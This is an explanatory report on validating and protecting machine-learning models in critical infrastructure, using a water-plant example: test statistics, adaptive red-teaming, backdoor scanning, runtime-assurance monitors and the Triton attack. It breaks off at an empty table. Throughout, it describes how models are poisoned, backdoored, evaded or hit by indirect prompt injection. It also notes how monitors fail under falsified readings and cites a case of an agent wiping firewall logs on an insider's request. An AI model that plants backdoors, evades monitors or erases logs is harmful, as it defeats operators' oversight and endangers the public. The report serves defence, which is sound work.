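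A publisher's signature reduces a utility's dependence on the repository, provided that the publisher keeps the private key elsewhere and the utility gets the public key through another channel. The utility can also store its own copy of each model it has approved, with a hash that the repository can't change. If the repository later reports an intrusion, the utility can keep running its approved copy while it compares the files. It has no earlier copy to compare if it first downloads a model after the intrusion.

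## How should a model be validated before and during service?

Operators have to decide whether to use a model even when they can't prove from its data or weights that it is safe. The usual test is accuracy on a held-out set, a group of examples that engineers set aside before training. This measures how well the model handles data like its training data. It isn't evidence of security, because an attacker can choose inputs of a different kind.

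### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model gives a wrong output on an unknown share p of its inputs. The chance that it passes n independent, randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is a 95 per cent upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, n clean tests in a row would happen less than one time in 20. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.1 per cent, the same rate that gave the water plant about 525 false alarms a year.

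The tests also have to be independent. At the water plant, 3,000 consecutive minutes cover just over two days, perhaps with the same weather and the same pumps running throughout. If those minutes amount to only ten independent tests, the bound rises to about 26 per cent.

Even with perfect independence, the bound applies only to random failure. Suppose a backdoor's trigger is one particular pattern of 32 bits. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible patterns, so the chance that 3,000 random tests would include the trigger is about one in 1.4 million. Real readings aren't random bits, and some models respond to part of a trigger, so tests could be more likely to find the backdoor in practice. But an attacker can also pick a pattern that never occurs in normal operation. The engineer's bound of 0.1 per cent would then be correct, but the attacker could still make the model fail whenever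 they chose.

The same gap appears with evasion: the undefended CIFAR-10 model did well on clean photographs and failed on every attacked one.

A poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one on held-out data. Engineers often split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so any poison ends up in both. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test readings at the water plant come from an attacker, and that the historian lists them as normal. A clean detector raises an alarm on all 100, and the test counts those alarms as errors. The poisoned detector raises no alarm on them and scores one percentage point higher.

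### Why most alarms are false

Accuracy is also misleading because attacks are rare, which is also why most of the water plant's alarms were false. Suppose one window of readings in 10,000 contains an attack. A detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99 per cent accurate. A far more useful detector, which catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of normal windows, is only 99 per cent accurate.

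Its alarms are still hard to act on. Of a million windows, 100 contain an attack, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 are normal, and it raises a false alarm on 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98 per cent

or about one in 100. With one-minute windows, this assumes about one attack window a week, and most plants probably face far fewer. If only one window in a million contained an attack, about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

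Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.01 per cent of normal windows would raise it to about 50 per cent. Engineers might try to reach that false-alarm rate by waiting for two alarms in a row, since 1 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.01 per cent. That works only if false alarms are independent, and a pump test that sets off one will probably set off the next.

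Because attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real can be much lower in service than in testing. If half the windows in a test set contain attacks, 99 per cent of this detector's alarms in the test are real. An operator comparing products should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculate the share of real alarms for several assumed attack rates.

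### A sequence of tests

CISA recommends testing an AI system first on dedicated test infrastructure, then on more realistic non-production systems, and only then in production. NSA lists adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification among the tasks for verifying a model. The table combines this advice with checks for evasion, poisoning and backdoors.

| Step | Evasion | Poisoning | Backdoor | What it misses |
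|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written threat model and acceptance limits | Which live signals an attacker could falsify | Who can write to the training data | Who supplies the weights and code | Attackers nobody thought of |
| Separate test set | Missed sabotage, but not the effect of inputs made to deceive | A shift in what the model accepts as normal | Almost nothing | Poison aimed at a few inputs |
| Adaptive attacks | The easiest manipulation the testers can find | How much false data gets through to retraining | Whether the operator's checks catch a planted backdoor | Attacks beyond the testers' skill or time |
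| Backdoor inspection | Little | Backdoors planted through data, but not a general shift | Triggers of familiar kinds | Weak, unusual or cryptographic backdoors |
| Simulation, then hardware in the loop | Whether false readings still work after rounding and delay | Simulated sabotage that the model now accepts | Whether a known trigger survives the real equipment | Anything the simulator leaves out |
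| Running beside the existing system | Little, unless someone attacks during the trial | Disagreements with the older system | Little, because the trigger is absent | An attacker who waits; poison that affects both systems |
| Limited release | How staff respond to a staged deception | False data that enters through staff feedback | Little, though a small release limits the harm | An attacker who waits for the full release |

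The operator should write down measurable acceptance limits before testing starts, so that nobody can relax them after seeing the results. The water plant might require that an attacker who controls two of the forty sensors cannot hide a one-metre overflow for more than ten minutes. It might also allow at most one false alarm a month on average and at most five seconds per verdict.

A separate test set needs its own instruments and staff, and storage that the training team cannot change. In the earlier example of the altered controller, testing the poisoned detector on readings from a portable gauge might have made it raise alarms during ordinary operation. The engineers would then have learned that the two records disagreed.

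The test set also needs staged overflows and leaks, but few plants can stage many, which limits what the test can prove. If the detector catches all 30 staged events, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, even for the kinds of sabotage in the test. The test set also loses value if engineers adjust the model each time it scores badly, because they are in effect training on the test. They should therefore keep part of the set unopened until the final decision.

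### Attacks by people who know the defence

According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive attack has to come after the developers have completely specified the defence, and only the threat model may restrict it. If engineers repair the defence after a test, the testers have to attack the repaired version too.

The same paper recommends scoring a defence by the best attack on each input. Suppose one attack hides 20 of 100 staged overflows from a detector and a second attack hides 20 others. The detector catches 80 in each test, but an attacker can use whichever attack works for each overflow, so the detector's score should be 60.

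Researchers now accept adaptive testing but don't always do it well. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new evasion defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But some developers of the 13 defences they broke had reused an attack designed for another defence without adapting it to their own. The developers also hadn't searched thoroughly for weak points. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried, and needed only techniques already in the literature.

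Testers begin by reading the defence's design and source code and guessing which part is weakest. A complicated defence often depends on one or two components, and attacking those may be enough to defeat it. The testers then choose a score for the attack program to maximise. Many evaluations go wrong at this step. If a higher score doesn't bring the attack closer to success, even an attack that reaches the highest possible score can fail, and the defence looks strong when it isn't. When an attack fails, the testers study why and revise it.

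At the water plant, a red team (a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission) would get the detector's weights, the alarm threshold, the tank equation and the retraining schedule. It would attack the detector and the physical check together, because a real attacker has to get past both. To test for poisoning, it could feed false readings into a copy of the historian, retrain the detector several times in a day, and check whether the detector then misses an overflow.

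Erba and colleagues' black-box attack worked without this much knowledge, and Volt Typhoon copied plant diagrams from its victims, so these tests are relevant even if real attackers rarely know this much. An operator can also run the tests at several levels of attacker knowledge. If the defence fails only when the red team has the weights, the operator learns that the weights need protection.

Language models in the business network need the same testing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper on malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads, criticises many academic evaluations for using attacks that don't adapt to the defence. Google therefore tested its own defences with attacks adapted to each one.

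Developers of backdoor defences have a more mixed record on adaptive testing. About 58 per cent of the defences Abad and colleagues reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, although the same researchers remark that adaptive testing almost never happens. The share is higher at security conferences (67 per cent) than at AI conferences (55 per cent). These figures don't show how well the developers tested.

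Testers should also include simple attacks, because Abad and colleagues found that a defence can handle hard cases and still fail on easy ones. In one set of tests, a simple visible trigger worked 93.8 per cent of the time against a defence that should have stopped it easily.

A scanner's published score may also not apply to the type of model a plant uses. The red team can check this by planting backdoors of different strengths in copies of the plant's detector and mixing them with clean copies. If the scanner finds 18 of 20 backdoors and flags none of 20 clean copies, the operator has some evidence that it works on this type of model, but only for triggers the team thought of. Even with no false alarms on 20 clean copies, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 14 per cent.

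### From simulation to limited release

In a simulator, the team can test a tank overflow thousands of times without spilling any water. According to CISA, rough simulations are useful early on because they allow faster rounds of testing, and virtual controllers speed up the work when the physical effects don't matter. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects a real controller to a simulated plant, is more realistic. When the controller opens a simulated valve, it receives the readings that would follow.

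Running the model on the plant's own hardware can change the test result in either direction. Rounding in the controller may destroy a backdoor trigger, but a defence that runs the model several hundred times per verdict may miss its deadline. Tests on recorded readings can miss an attack like Pasikhani and colleagues', which delays messages without altering their values, unless the recording includes each message's arrival time.

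CISA also warns against exposing production data in a test environment. Readings from a working plant could help an attacker plan, but realistic tests need realistic data. The operator can use real readings on a test system kept off the network and delete them afterwards, or use simulated readings and accept a less realistic test.

Next, the model runs on live data beside the existing system. The team records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. The 3/n rule helps decide how long this should last. To show that false alarms average no more than one a month, the model has to run for about three months without any. If it raises one, the run has to last nearly five months. Those months should include the conditions that tend to cause trouble, such as hard frost, which a trial from May to July would miss.

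A quiet trial is good evidence about false alarms but very weak evidence about attacks, because there may not have been any. Against poisoning, the trial is most useful for comparing the new system with the old one. When only the old system raises an alarm, engineers can investigate why. They will learn little, however, if both systems were trained on the same poisoned historical data.

In the last step, the model controls a small part of the plant, such as one tank that staff can run by hand. The operator then sees how people respond to the model's alarms, which no simulator shows well. An attacker who knows about the trial can leave that tank alone, so months without an incident do not prove that the model is secure. The operator should therefore widen the release only as far as the earlier tests support.

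### Testing a model already in service

NSA's advice to validate a model again after user feedback also applies to any new data, but a plant that retrains every three months can't run all seven steps each time. It could repeat the quick automatic tests after every retraining, and repeat the red-team exercise once a year or when the design, the supplier or the threat model changes. Engineers should compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that went through all seven steps, because they need a fixed point of comparison, as they do with slow drift in the data.

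Reference inputs with known answers make this comparison easy. The engineers already use simulated overflows to distinguish drift from poisoning, and they can add normal days and staged leaks to that set. They can store a hash of the set separately. For each input, they record the detector's exact error as well as its verdict.

Between retrainings, the errors on these inputs shouldn't change beyond tiny rounding differences. If they do, somebody has changed the model or the software around it. Comparing the errors can expose a replaced weights file even when every verdict is still correct, but not a backdoor like Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check, which leaves the output unchanged on every input without the trigger. An attacker who obtains the reference set could also train a replacement to match it, so the operator should keep the set secret and occasionally add new cases.

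CISA also tells operators to keep timestamped logs of the inputs and outputs of AI components, and to identify the AI in those logs in a way that clearly distinguishes it from people and other machines. For a maintenance model, it suggests statistical checks that raise an alarm when the model predicts an unusual amount of downtime.

Logging a small detector's inputs takes little storage. Forty signals recorded once a minute produce about 21 million values a year, which take up less than 200 megabytes. If researchers later discover a trigger in a widely used model, the operator can search years of inputs for it. Engineers can also run old inputs through a new model to see where its results differ. The choice is harder for a hospital, because a log of scans and notes contains patient records that it has to protect.

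### How much testing actually happens?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to raise the standard of testing through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences mostly work only against particular attacks, and common measures of robustness are often too simple to be relevant to security. The programme therefore paid for test tools as well as new defences.

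DARPA (2021) made those tools public. Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers can repeat an evaluation and vary the scenario. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models against evasion, poisoning and some other attacks. APRICOT is a dataset for testing whether physical patches fool systems that detect objects in images. Google contributed a collection of defences known to be broken, so that testers can practise finding the faults. An operator could use that collection to screen a red team before hiring it.

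Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, compared this openness to cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them. Attackers can also download the tools, but a defence that fails against public tools would probably have failed anyway, and it is better for the operator to find the weakness before an attacker does.

The programme's effect on systems in use is harder to judge. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Some of the tools went to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called the resulting defences state of the art but gave no figures.

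SABER, a later DARPA programme, is building a red team for military AI. DARPA says nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says no well-developed capability exists to assess military AI systems once they are in use.

The energy sector has gained several test facilities since 2025. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced Mjölnir, a platform where utilities and suppliers can upload a model and run adversarial tests on it. Users can then measure how much more robust one model is than another under the same attacks, which could help a utility choose between two load-forecasting models. The announcement gives no results or prices and doesn't specify which attacks the tests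 include.

Language models and AI agents need different tests, because their behaviour also depends on their instructions, their tools and the systems they work with. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir that lets users change one of these factors at a time and measure the effect. Stormbreaker can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails, and that failure point is more informative to an operator than a pass mark.

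Idaho National Laboratory can test AI with real grid equipment. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes a voluntary programme that will use the laboratory's full-scale test grid, which handles up to 138 kilovolts. At the programme's first workshop, many vendors and manufacturers acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the AI tools they were eager to sell. NLR, another US national laboratory, offers red-team tests of AI models in an isolated environment, on a platform that can connect to real devices.

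No published survey appears to measure how many infrastructure operators test for evasion, poisoning or backdoors. The nearest figures come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, a survey of organisations in many sectors. The share with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37 per cent in 2025 to 64 per cent in 2026. In 2026, 40 per cent reviewed their tools periodically and 24 per cent did so only once, while about a third had no process. These figures probably overstate how many organisations test for such attacks, because an organisation could answer yes after sending the supplier a questionnaire.

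*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Some cases of evasion and poisoning had occurred in practice, though the participants came from many industries and worried more about ordinary security problems. While 82 per cent reported knowledge of machine learning, only 28.7 per cent reported knowledge of attacks on it. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and online communities, including one devoted to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and several people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little. The survey also predates most of the AI tools now on sale, so the share may have risen or fallen since.

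### Can a small utility afford this?

A town utility with a handful of technical staff can't maintain a red team that understands both pumps and neural networks. If every model must go through all seven validation steps, small operators will either skip validation or go without useful tools. Going without them would also be bad for safety, since a detector with known weaknesses may still catch intrusions that nobody would otherwise notice.

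Much of the expensive work needs to be done only once per product. If 200 utilities buy the same detector, a single red team can study its design, scan the supplied weights and look for ways around its defences. CISA says operators may obtain proof of a vendor's own security audits instead of conducting them. The proof is more convincing if an independent laboratory did the testing, because a vendor has little reason to hire the people most likely to break its product.

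Huffman reports that Idaho's programme copies an existing government scheme for testing industrial control systems, with a published method and voluntary participation by utilities and suppliers. Power industry trade groups are helping to shape it. However, a voluntary scheme may attract mainly suppliers who expect to do well, unless buyers start asking for the results.

Small operators may also be the least able to take part. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 49 per cent of the largest employers had responded to geopolitical tensions by working more closely with government agencies or information-sharing groups, compared with 26 per cent of those with 1,000 employees or fewer. The question wasn't about AI testing, but the same shortage of staff would affect both.

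A shared testing laboratory that holds models from hundreds of utilities would be an attractive target. CISA warns that centralising operational data gives attackers material to target sabotage more precisely. Suppliers may also tune their products to the shared test. The laboratory can limit this by writing new attacks for each round and keeping some of them secret until it has tested the products.

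A shared test can't cover the data that each utility adds later. If the detector retrains on local readings, it is no longer the version the laboratory examined, and a dishonest contractor can poison it after the test. The utility has to do this part of the validation itself, but it is also the cheapest part. It requires a technician with a portable gauge, a few staged leaks, a fixed set of reference inputs, a log, and a few months of running the detector beside the old system. The supplier could include the software for this with the product.

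If a utility can't do even that, it can still use the model only for advice and keep relying on its existing alarms and controls. It can also buy a version that doesn't retrain on site. This version will raise more false alarms as the equipment ages, but it will remain the model that the laboratory tested.

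## What limits the damage when a model is wrong or compromised?

A model that has passed every test can still give a wrong output, and an attacker may choose when it does. Operators can design the plant around the model to limit the harm. They can restrict what the model can change, put a simpler system in charge when the process nears a dangerous state, and stay able to run the plant without AI. Most of these measures work the same way whether the cause is evasion, poisoning, a backdoor or an ordinary error.

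### The joint guidance of December 2025

The main official advice for plants is the guidance on AI in OT that CISA wrote with NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following it is voluntary. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks, how developers build it securely and what staff need to learn.
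2. Consider whether AI suits the task better than established technology, and how it would fit into the plant.
3. Set up governance and testing.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back into the OT network. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend sending it one way through a staging area that the operator audits. An intruder who takes over a maintenance model on an office server then has no open route to the pumps.

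For AI inside the plant, operators should set safe operating bounds for the devices and limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop. They should also decide in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual procedures, and keep those ready. At the water plant, staff might go back to fixed alarm limits if the detector misses one of its reference overflows or takes more than five seconds per verdict. A threshold based on false alarms needs more care, because an attacker could cause false alarms to force the switch.

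The agencies are particularly firm about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They cite reliability, because a language model can invent a plausible but false answer. Backdoors are another reason, because a small number of documents can plant one in a language model.

The guidance doesn't explain how to calculate a safe bound or how early a fallback has to act. It leaves both to the operator, but control engineers have a method for calculating them.

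### A simple controller behind the learned one

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. In a common version, the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the process, a simple backup controller stands by, and a monitor switches control between them.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule, and the safe set contains only those from which the controller can also prevent a later violation. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it has left the safe set because it can no longer stop in time. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the process is still in the safe set.

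Suppose a learned controller at the water plant adjusts a tank's inlet valve to save pumping costs. The tank has a cross-section of 100 square metres and overflows at 4.50 metres. The backup controller simply closes the inlet. For the worst case, the engineers assume an inflow of 300 cubic metres an hour and no outflow, so the level rises at v = 5 centimetres a minute. The monitor hands control to the backup if

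h + vΔt + vT/2 + e ≥ 4.50 metres

where h is the measured level. The other terms are safety margins:

- vΔt is the rise before the next check. The monitor checks once a minute, so this is 5 centimetres.
- vT/2 is the rise while the valve closes. Closing takes T = 4 minutes, during which the inflow averages half its maximum, so this is 10 centimetres.
- e is the sensor's largest error, 3 centimetres.

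The margins add up to 18 centimetres, so the backup takes over at a reading of 4.32 metres. If the reading is just below that at one check, the true level could be almost 4.35 metres. It could then rise to at most 4.40 metres by the next check and 4.50 metres by the time the valve has closed.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds for any primary controller, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when that controller changes. So a poisoned or backdoored controller is no more able to overflow the tank than a sound one, as long as the valve, sensor and monitor work as assumed.

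This protection leaves some capacity unused at the top of the tank. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes the general problem that the learned controller has only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the backup. At the water plant, engineers could give the controller more room by using the outflow meter. If the meter shows 100 cubic metres an hour leaving the tank, the margin shrinks to about 11 centimetres and the backup can wait until the water reaches 4.39 metres. But if an attacker makes the meter show that figure when nothing is leaving, the rule lets in about 7 centimetres too much water. The cautious rule isn't vulnerable to this attack because it doesn't use the meter.

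Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. In the traditional design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's own design retrains the neural controller after it gives a potentially unsafe command and returns control to it. This suits a controller with ordinary faults, but after an attack the new training data might include the attacker's false readings.

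Returning control to the model automatically is risky even without retraining. If the water plant returned control at 4.00 metres, a backdoored controller could open the inlet again each time, and the valve would close and reopen about every 40 minutes until it wore out. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which keep the backup in charge until a set condition is met. At the plant, that condition could be an engineer's approval.

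Closing the inlet is safe only for a while, because with 100 cubic metres an hour leaving, the tank would be empty in a little over four hours. *Sound and Complete Runtime Security Monitor for Application Software* (2016), which also uses a water tank example, warns that a monitor whose conditions are too weak may allow undesired behaviour. The plant therefore needs a second rule for low levels, and somebody who can take over within four hours.

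The monitor also does not stop harm that occurs within the safe set. Pasikhani and colleagues' cautious attack kept the mixing plant only about 3 per cent off its targets, so a monitor with bounds wider than that would not have acted. Most of the evidence for Simplex with neural networks comes from vehicles and laboratory machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested it on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

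### When the monitor receives false readings

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on AI agents in power grids, points out that Simplex designs assume the monitor's readings reflect the true state of the process. If an attacker freezes the level reading at 3.00 metres, as in the earlier example, while the tank fills at 3.3 centimetres a minute, the water reaches the rim after 45 minutes. The monitor does nothing, because 3.00 metres is well within the limit.

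Researchers have studied monitors that make random errors, but *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) reports finding no earlier work on deliberate corruption of the monitor's inputs in this type of architecture. The formal guarantees are therefore weakest against deliberate attacks, which are the main concern here.

More sensors help if the attacker can't reach them all. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) shows that a vehicle with three speed sensors and a voting rule stays safe if an attacker controls any one sensor. At the water plant, the monitor could use the median of three level sensors, so an attacker would have to falsify two sensors to control the median.

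The sensors and the layers of protection also have to fail independently. Suppose a controller and its backup each fail on one occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If one in ten of the controller's failures has a cause that also disables the backup, both fail at least once in 1,000. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites experiments in which separately developed versions of a program failed together more often than independence would predict. An attacker can also look for a shared cause, such as one password that opens both systems.

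*S3A* (2012) describes a design that runs the backup controller and the monitor on separate hardware from the complex controller. It cites Stuxnet, which reprogrammed a plant's controllers, as proof that an attacker can compromise even a trusted controller.

### Safety systems and the Triton attack

Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, which monitors the process separately from the normal controls. When something dangerous happens, the system returns the process to a safe state or shuts it down. Engineers set the system's limits in advance, so an attacker can't shift them by poisoning a model's training data.

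Attackers have targeted these systems too. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. The US government attributes the attacks to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

According to Dark Reading, the intruders had first entered the company's office network that May. The safety system they reached oversaw burners and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) explains that the malware altered the controller's firmware in memory, which let the attackers run their own code on it by sending specially crafted network messages. US prosecutors say the attackers wanted to stop the safety system from working, according to TechTarget's *US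 indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*.

The Triton attack caused two emergency shutdowns, SecurityWeek reports. These were safe failures, but they are weak evidence that the safety system would have withstood a better version of the malware. The attackers also needed detailed preparation, because Triton worked only on one model of controller with particular firmware.

The Triton malware, which targeted a plant's safety controllers, involved no AI, but it shows why a plant that adds a learned controller can't assume its safety system will always work. The AI should be unable to write to the safety controller, and the two shouldn't share sensors, accounts or a network. A float switch wired directly to the pump is even harder to attack remotely because it has no firmware to alter.

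### Models that advise and models that act

The harm a model can do depends on its role. CISA distinguishes passive systems, which make recommendations, from active systems, which directly influence control. Problems in active systems can escalate before operators notice.

| Role | How a wrong output causes harm | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Advises staff | Someone acts on bad advice, or sees no reason to act | Independent measurements; fixed inspection dates |
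| Proposes actions for approval | Someone approves a harmful action out of habit | Limits that apply even to approved actions |
| Acts directly | Equipment moves before anyone notices | A monitor and backup controller; an independent safety system |

An advisory model can't operate a valve itself, but it can still cause damage if people follow its bad advice. The maintenance model trained on falsified failure dates learned to ignore strong vibration, so engineers who trust it may postpone a repair until the pump fails. The attacker doesn't have to bypass any safety control, because the engineers are authorized to postpone repairs. An anomaly detector that fails to raise an alarm does similar harm, because staff have no reason to investigate.

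A backdoor makes this problem worse because the model may give good advice for years, so staff may trust it most when the attacker uses the trigger.

Runtime assurance can catch some of the resulting mistakes, because the primary controller in Hobbs and colleagues' scheme can be a person. If the water plant's monitor also checks manual commands, the inlet will close at 4.32 metres even if an engineer opened it on a model's advice. A worn bearing crosses no such limit until it breaks. For slow damage like this, the operator could let the model bring an inspection forward but never postpone it beyond the manufacturer's interval. An attacker could still cause needless repairs. CISA gives premature replacement as the risk in its example of a maintenance model for a generator, and this usually costs less than a breakdown.

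### What people can catch

CISA and its partners rely heavily on human oversight but also list its weaknesses. Staff who depend on AI may miss whatever it misses. False alarms distract them and can lead to further mistakes. Staff may also lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. These are the agencies' judgements rather than measured effects, so an operator can't use them to decide how often staff should practise those skills or how many false alarms are too many.

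An operator who has to approve every change a controller proposes is unlikely to stay alert. Suppose the controller proposes 200 valve changes a day and the operator spends 30 seconds on each, or 100 minutes in total. If one proposal in 2,000 is harmful, the operator sees one every ten days, after approving about 2,000 harmless ones. If the software instead carries out routine changes within tight bounds and sends only the unusual 5 per cent for approval, the operator has ten decisions a day and several minutes for each. An attacker could then try to keep harmful changes within the bounds, so the bounds have to prevent harm without human review.

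Sometimes a person can't respond at all. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A warning sounded and the instructor called repeatedly over the radio, but an automatic system had to pull the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. If a tank takes 45 minutes to fill, an operator has time to phone someone. When a process moves too fast for a person to intervene, people can set the limits beforehand and investigate afterwards, but an automatic system has to act in between.

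CISA suggests training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a temperature or vibration sensor or their own senses, so that they remain able to question the model. An exercise that blanks the model's screen tests only part of this skill, because staff know at once that they can't rely on the model. A plant could also run exercises in which the screen falsely but convincingly shows normal operation.

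Language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, make oversight harder because they can act faster than people can follow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, covers agents in IT environments. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out plant control.

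The same guidance adds several rules that the 2025 document lacks. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, and they should consider how easily each action can be reversed. Agents should also have no write access to logs. In one of the guidance's examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

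ASD's ACSC also recommends having redundant agents check one another's outputs. This would catch some random mistakes, but two agents built on the same model would share any backdoor in it, and the same trigger could activate it in both.

### Responding to a suspected attack

CISA tells operators to cover AI failures in their incident response and safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI system. At the water plant, staff would first switch to the fallback and confirm the tank levels with independent gauges. They would then disconnect the model's outputs from controls and displays so that nobody acts on them.

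The next step is to preserve evidence before restoring anything. Engineers should copy the model's weights and settings, recent inputs and outputs, the logs and, if possible, the computer's memory. A restart erases the memory, including any trace of an attack that changed the running model without touching the stored file. Automatic recovery can also erase evidence. In Nesti and colleagues' design, the software that isolates the neural network can shut down a compromised system and restore a trusted backup. This limits the damage quickly, but engineers should save a copy of the compromised system first.

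Engineers also need to know what kind of attack they face, because restoring an old model won't help if the live readings are false. They can check by running the recorded inputs through an archived, approved copy of the model and comparing the readings with an independent gauge.

| Archived copy, given the same inputs | Independent gauge | What to suspect first |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same wrong output | Contradicts the readings | A failed sensor, evasion or a trigger in the live data |
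| Gives the same wrong output | Matches the readings | An error, poison or a backdoor already present in the archived copy |
| Gives a different output | Matches the readings | A change to the model or its software, or a bad retraining |
| Gives a different output | Contradicts the readings | More than one problem |

The newest backup may be poisoned in the same way as the current model, so the operator needs to restore a fully tested version from before the intrusion or retrain. The restored model should run without control over equipment until investigators know how the attackers got in.

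A fallback may therefore have to last for weeks. Checking tank levels by hand is much easier for one night than for a month, and a hospital can't stop reading scans while it waits for a replacement model. Operators should decide beforehand who would do the extra work and which services they would reduce.

### Does segmentation already contain AI?

Some control engineers think plants already have most of the protection they need. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says that a plant that follows the ISA/IEC 62443 standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". These standards divide a plant into zones and allow communication between them only through defined channels (conduits). Reynolds argues that the network will block an AI feature from communicating outside its zone unless someone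 has permitted it. Lee Coffey of the automation company Rockwell says in the same article that AI doesn't fundamentally change how a plant should manage cybersecurity.

Reynolds is right about several important risks. Segmentation can stop a product with built-in AI from sending plant data to its vendor. It also limits what an intruder can reach from a compromised model, and it makes poisoning harder because fewer people and machines can write to the historian. The official agencies broadly agree with Coffey. For example, ASD's ACSC advises organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks.

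The argument is much weaker against false data that arrives through a permitted channel. Suppose a utility's firewall accepts one file an hour from its weather service. An attacker who has broken into that service changes tomorrow's forecast temperature from 4 degrees to 12. The file comes from the right address, in the right format and at the right time, so the firewall lets it through. The forecasting model then underestimates the demand for heating. The false temperature may also enter the historian, whose data engineers later use to retrain the model.

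Stricter segmentation wouldn't stop attacks that arrive through channels the model needs to do its job, such as sensor readings on their way to the historian or a supplier's model updates. A one-way connection out of the plant protects the pumps from the AI server, but it still carries poisoned readings to that server. An engineer can then read the model's bad advice on a screen and change a setting in the plant.

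Reynolds's claim therefore holds for attacks that need a forbidden connection. The utility has to check the file's contents to catch the false temperature. A range check would reject 80 degrees but accept 12. Comparing the forecast with one from a second weather service, or with the utility's own thermometers once the day arrives, would be more likely to catch the error.

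## Do the defences help or hinder one another, and how should they be combined?

An operator who follows the advice so far will have several defences around one model. At the water plant, these might include adversarial training, a signed history of readings, a backdoor scan, the tank equation and a backup controller. Researchers have tested most defences against only one type of attack. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, criticise studying threats in isolation, because one attack can strengthen or weaken another. They cite an experiment in which planting a backdoor made it harder for a thief to copy the model. Defences also affect one another, sometimes strongly enough to change which ones an operator should choose.

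### Adversarial training and backdoors

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of identical networks on poisoned image collections, one in the ordinary way and the other with adversarial training. They put a small trigger in the corner of some training pictures, at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. All these pictures came from the class the attacker wanted the model to output, so their labels were correct. This attack is usually weak, because a network can recognise such pictures without learning the trigger.

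| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under evasion | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
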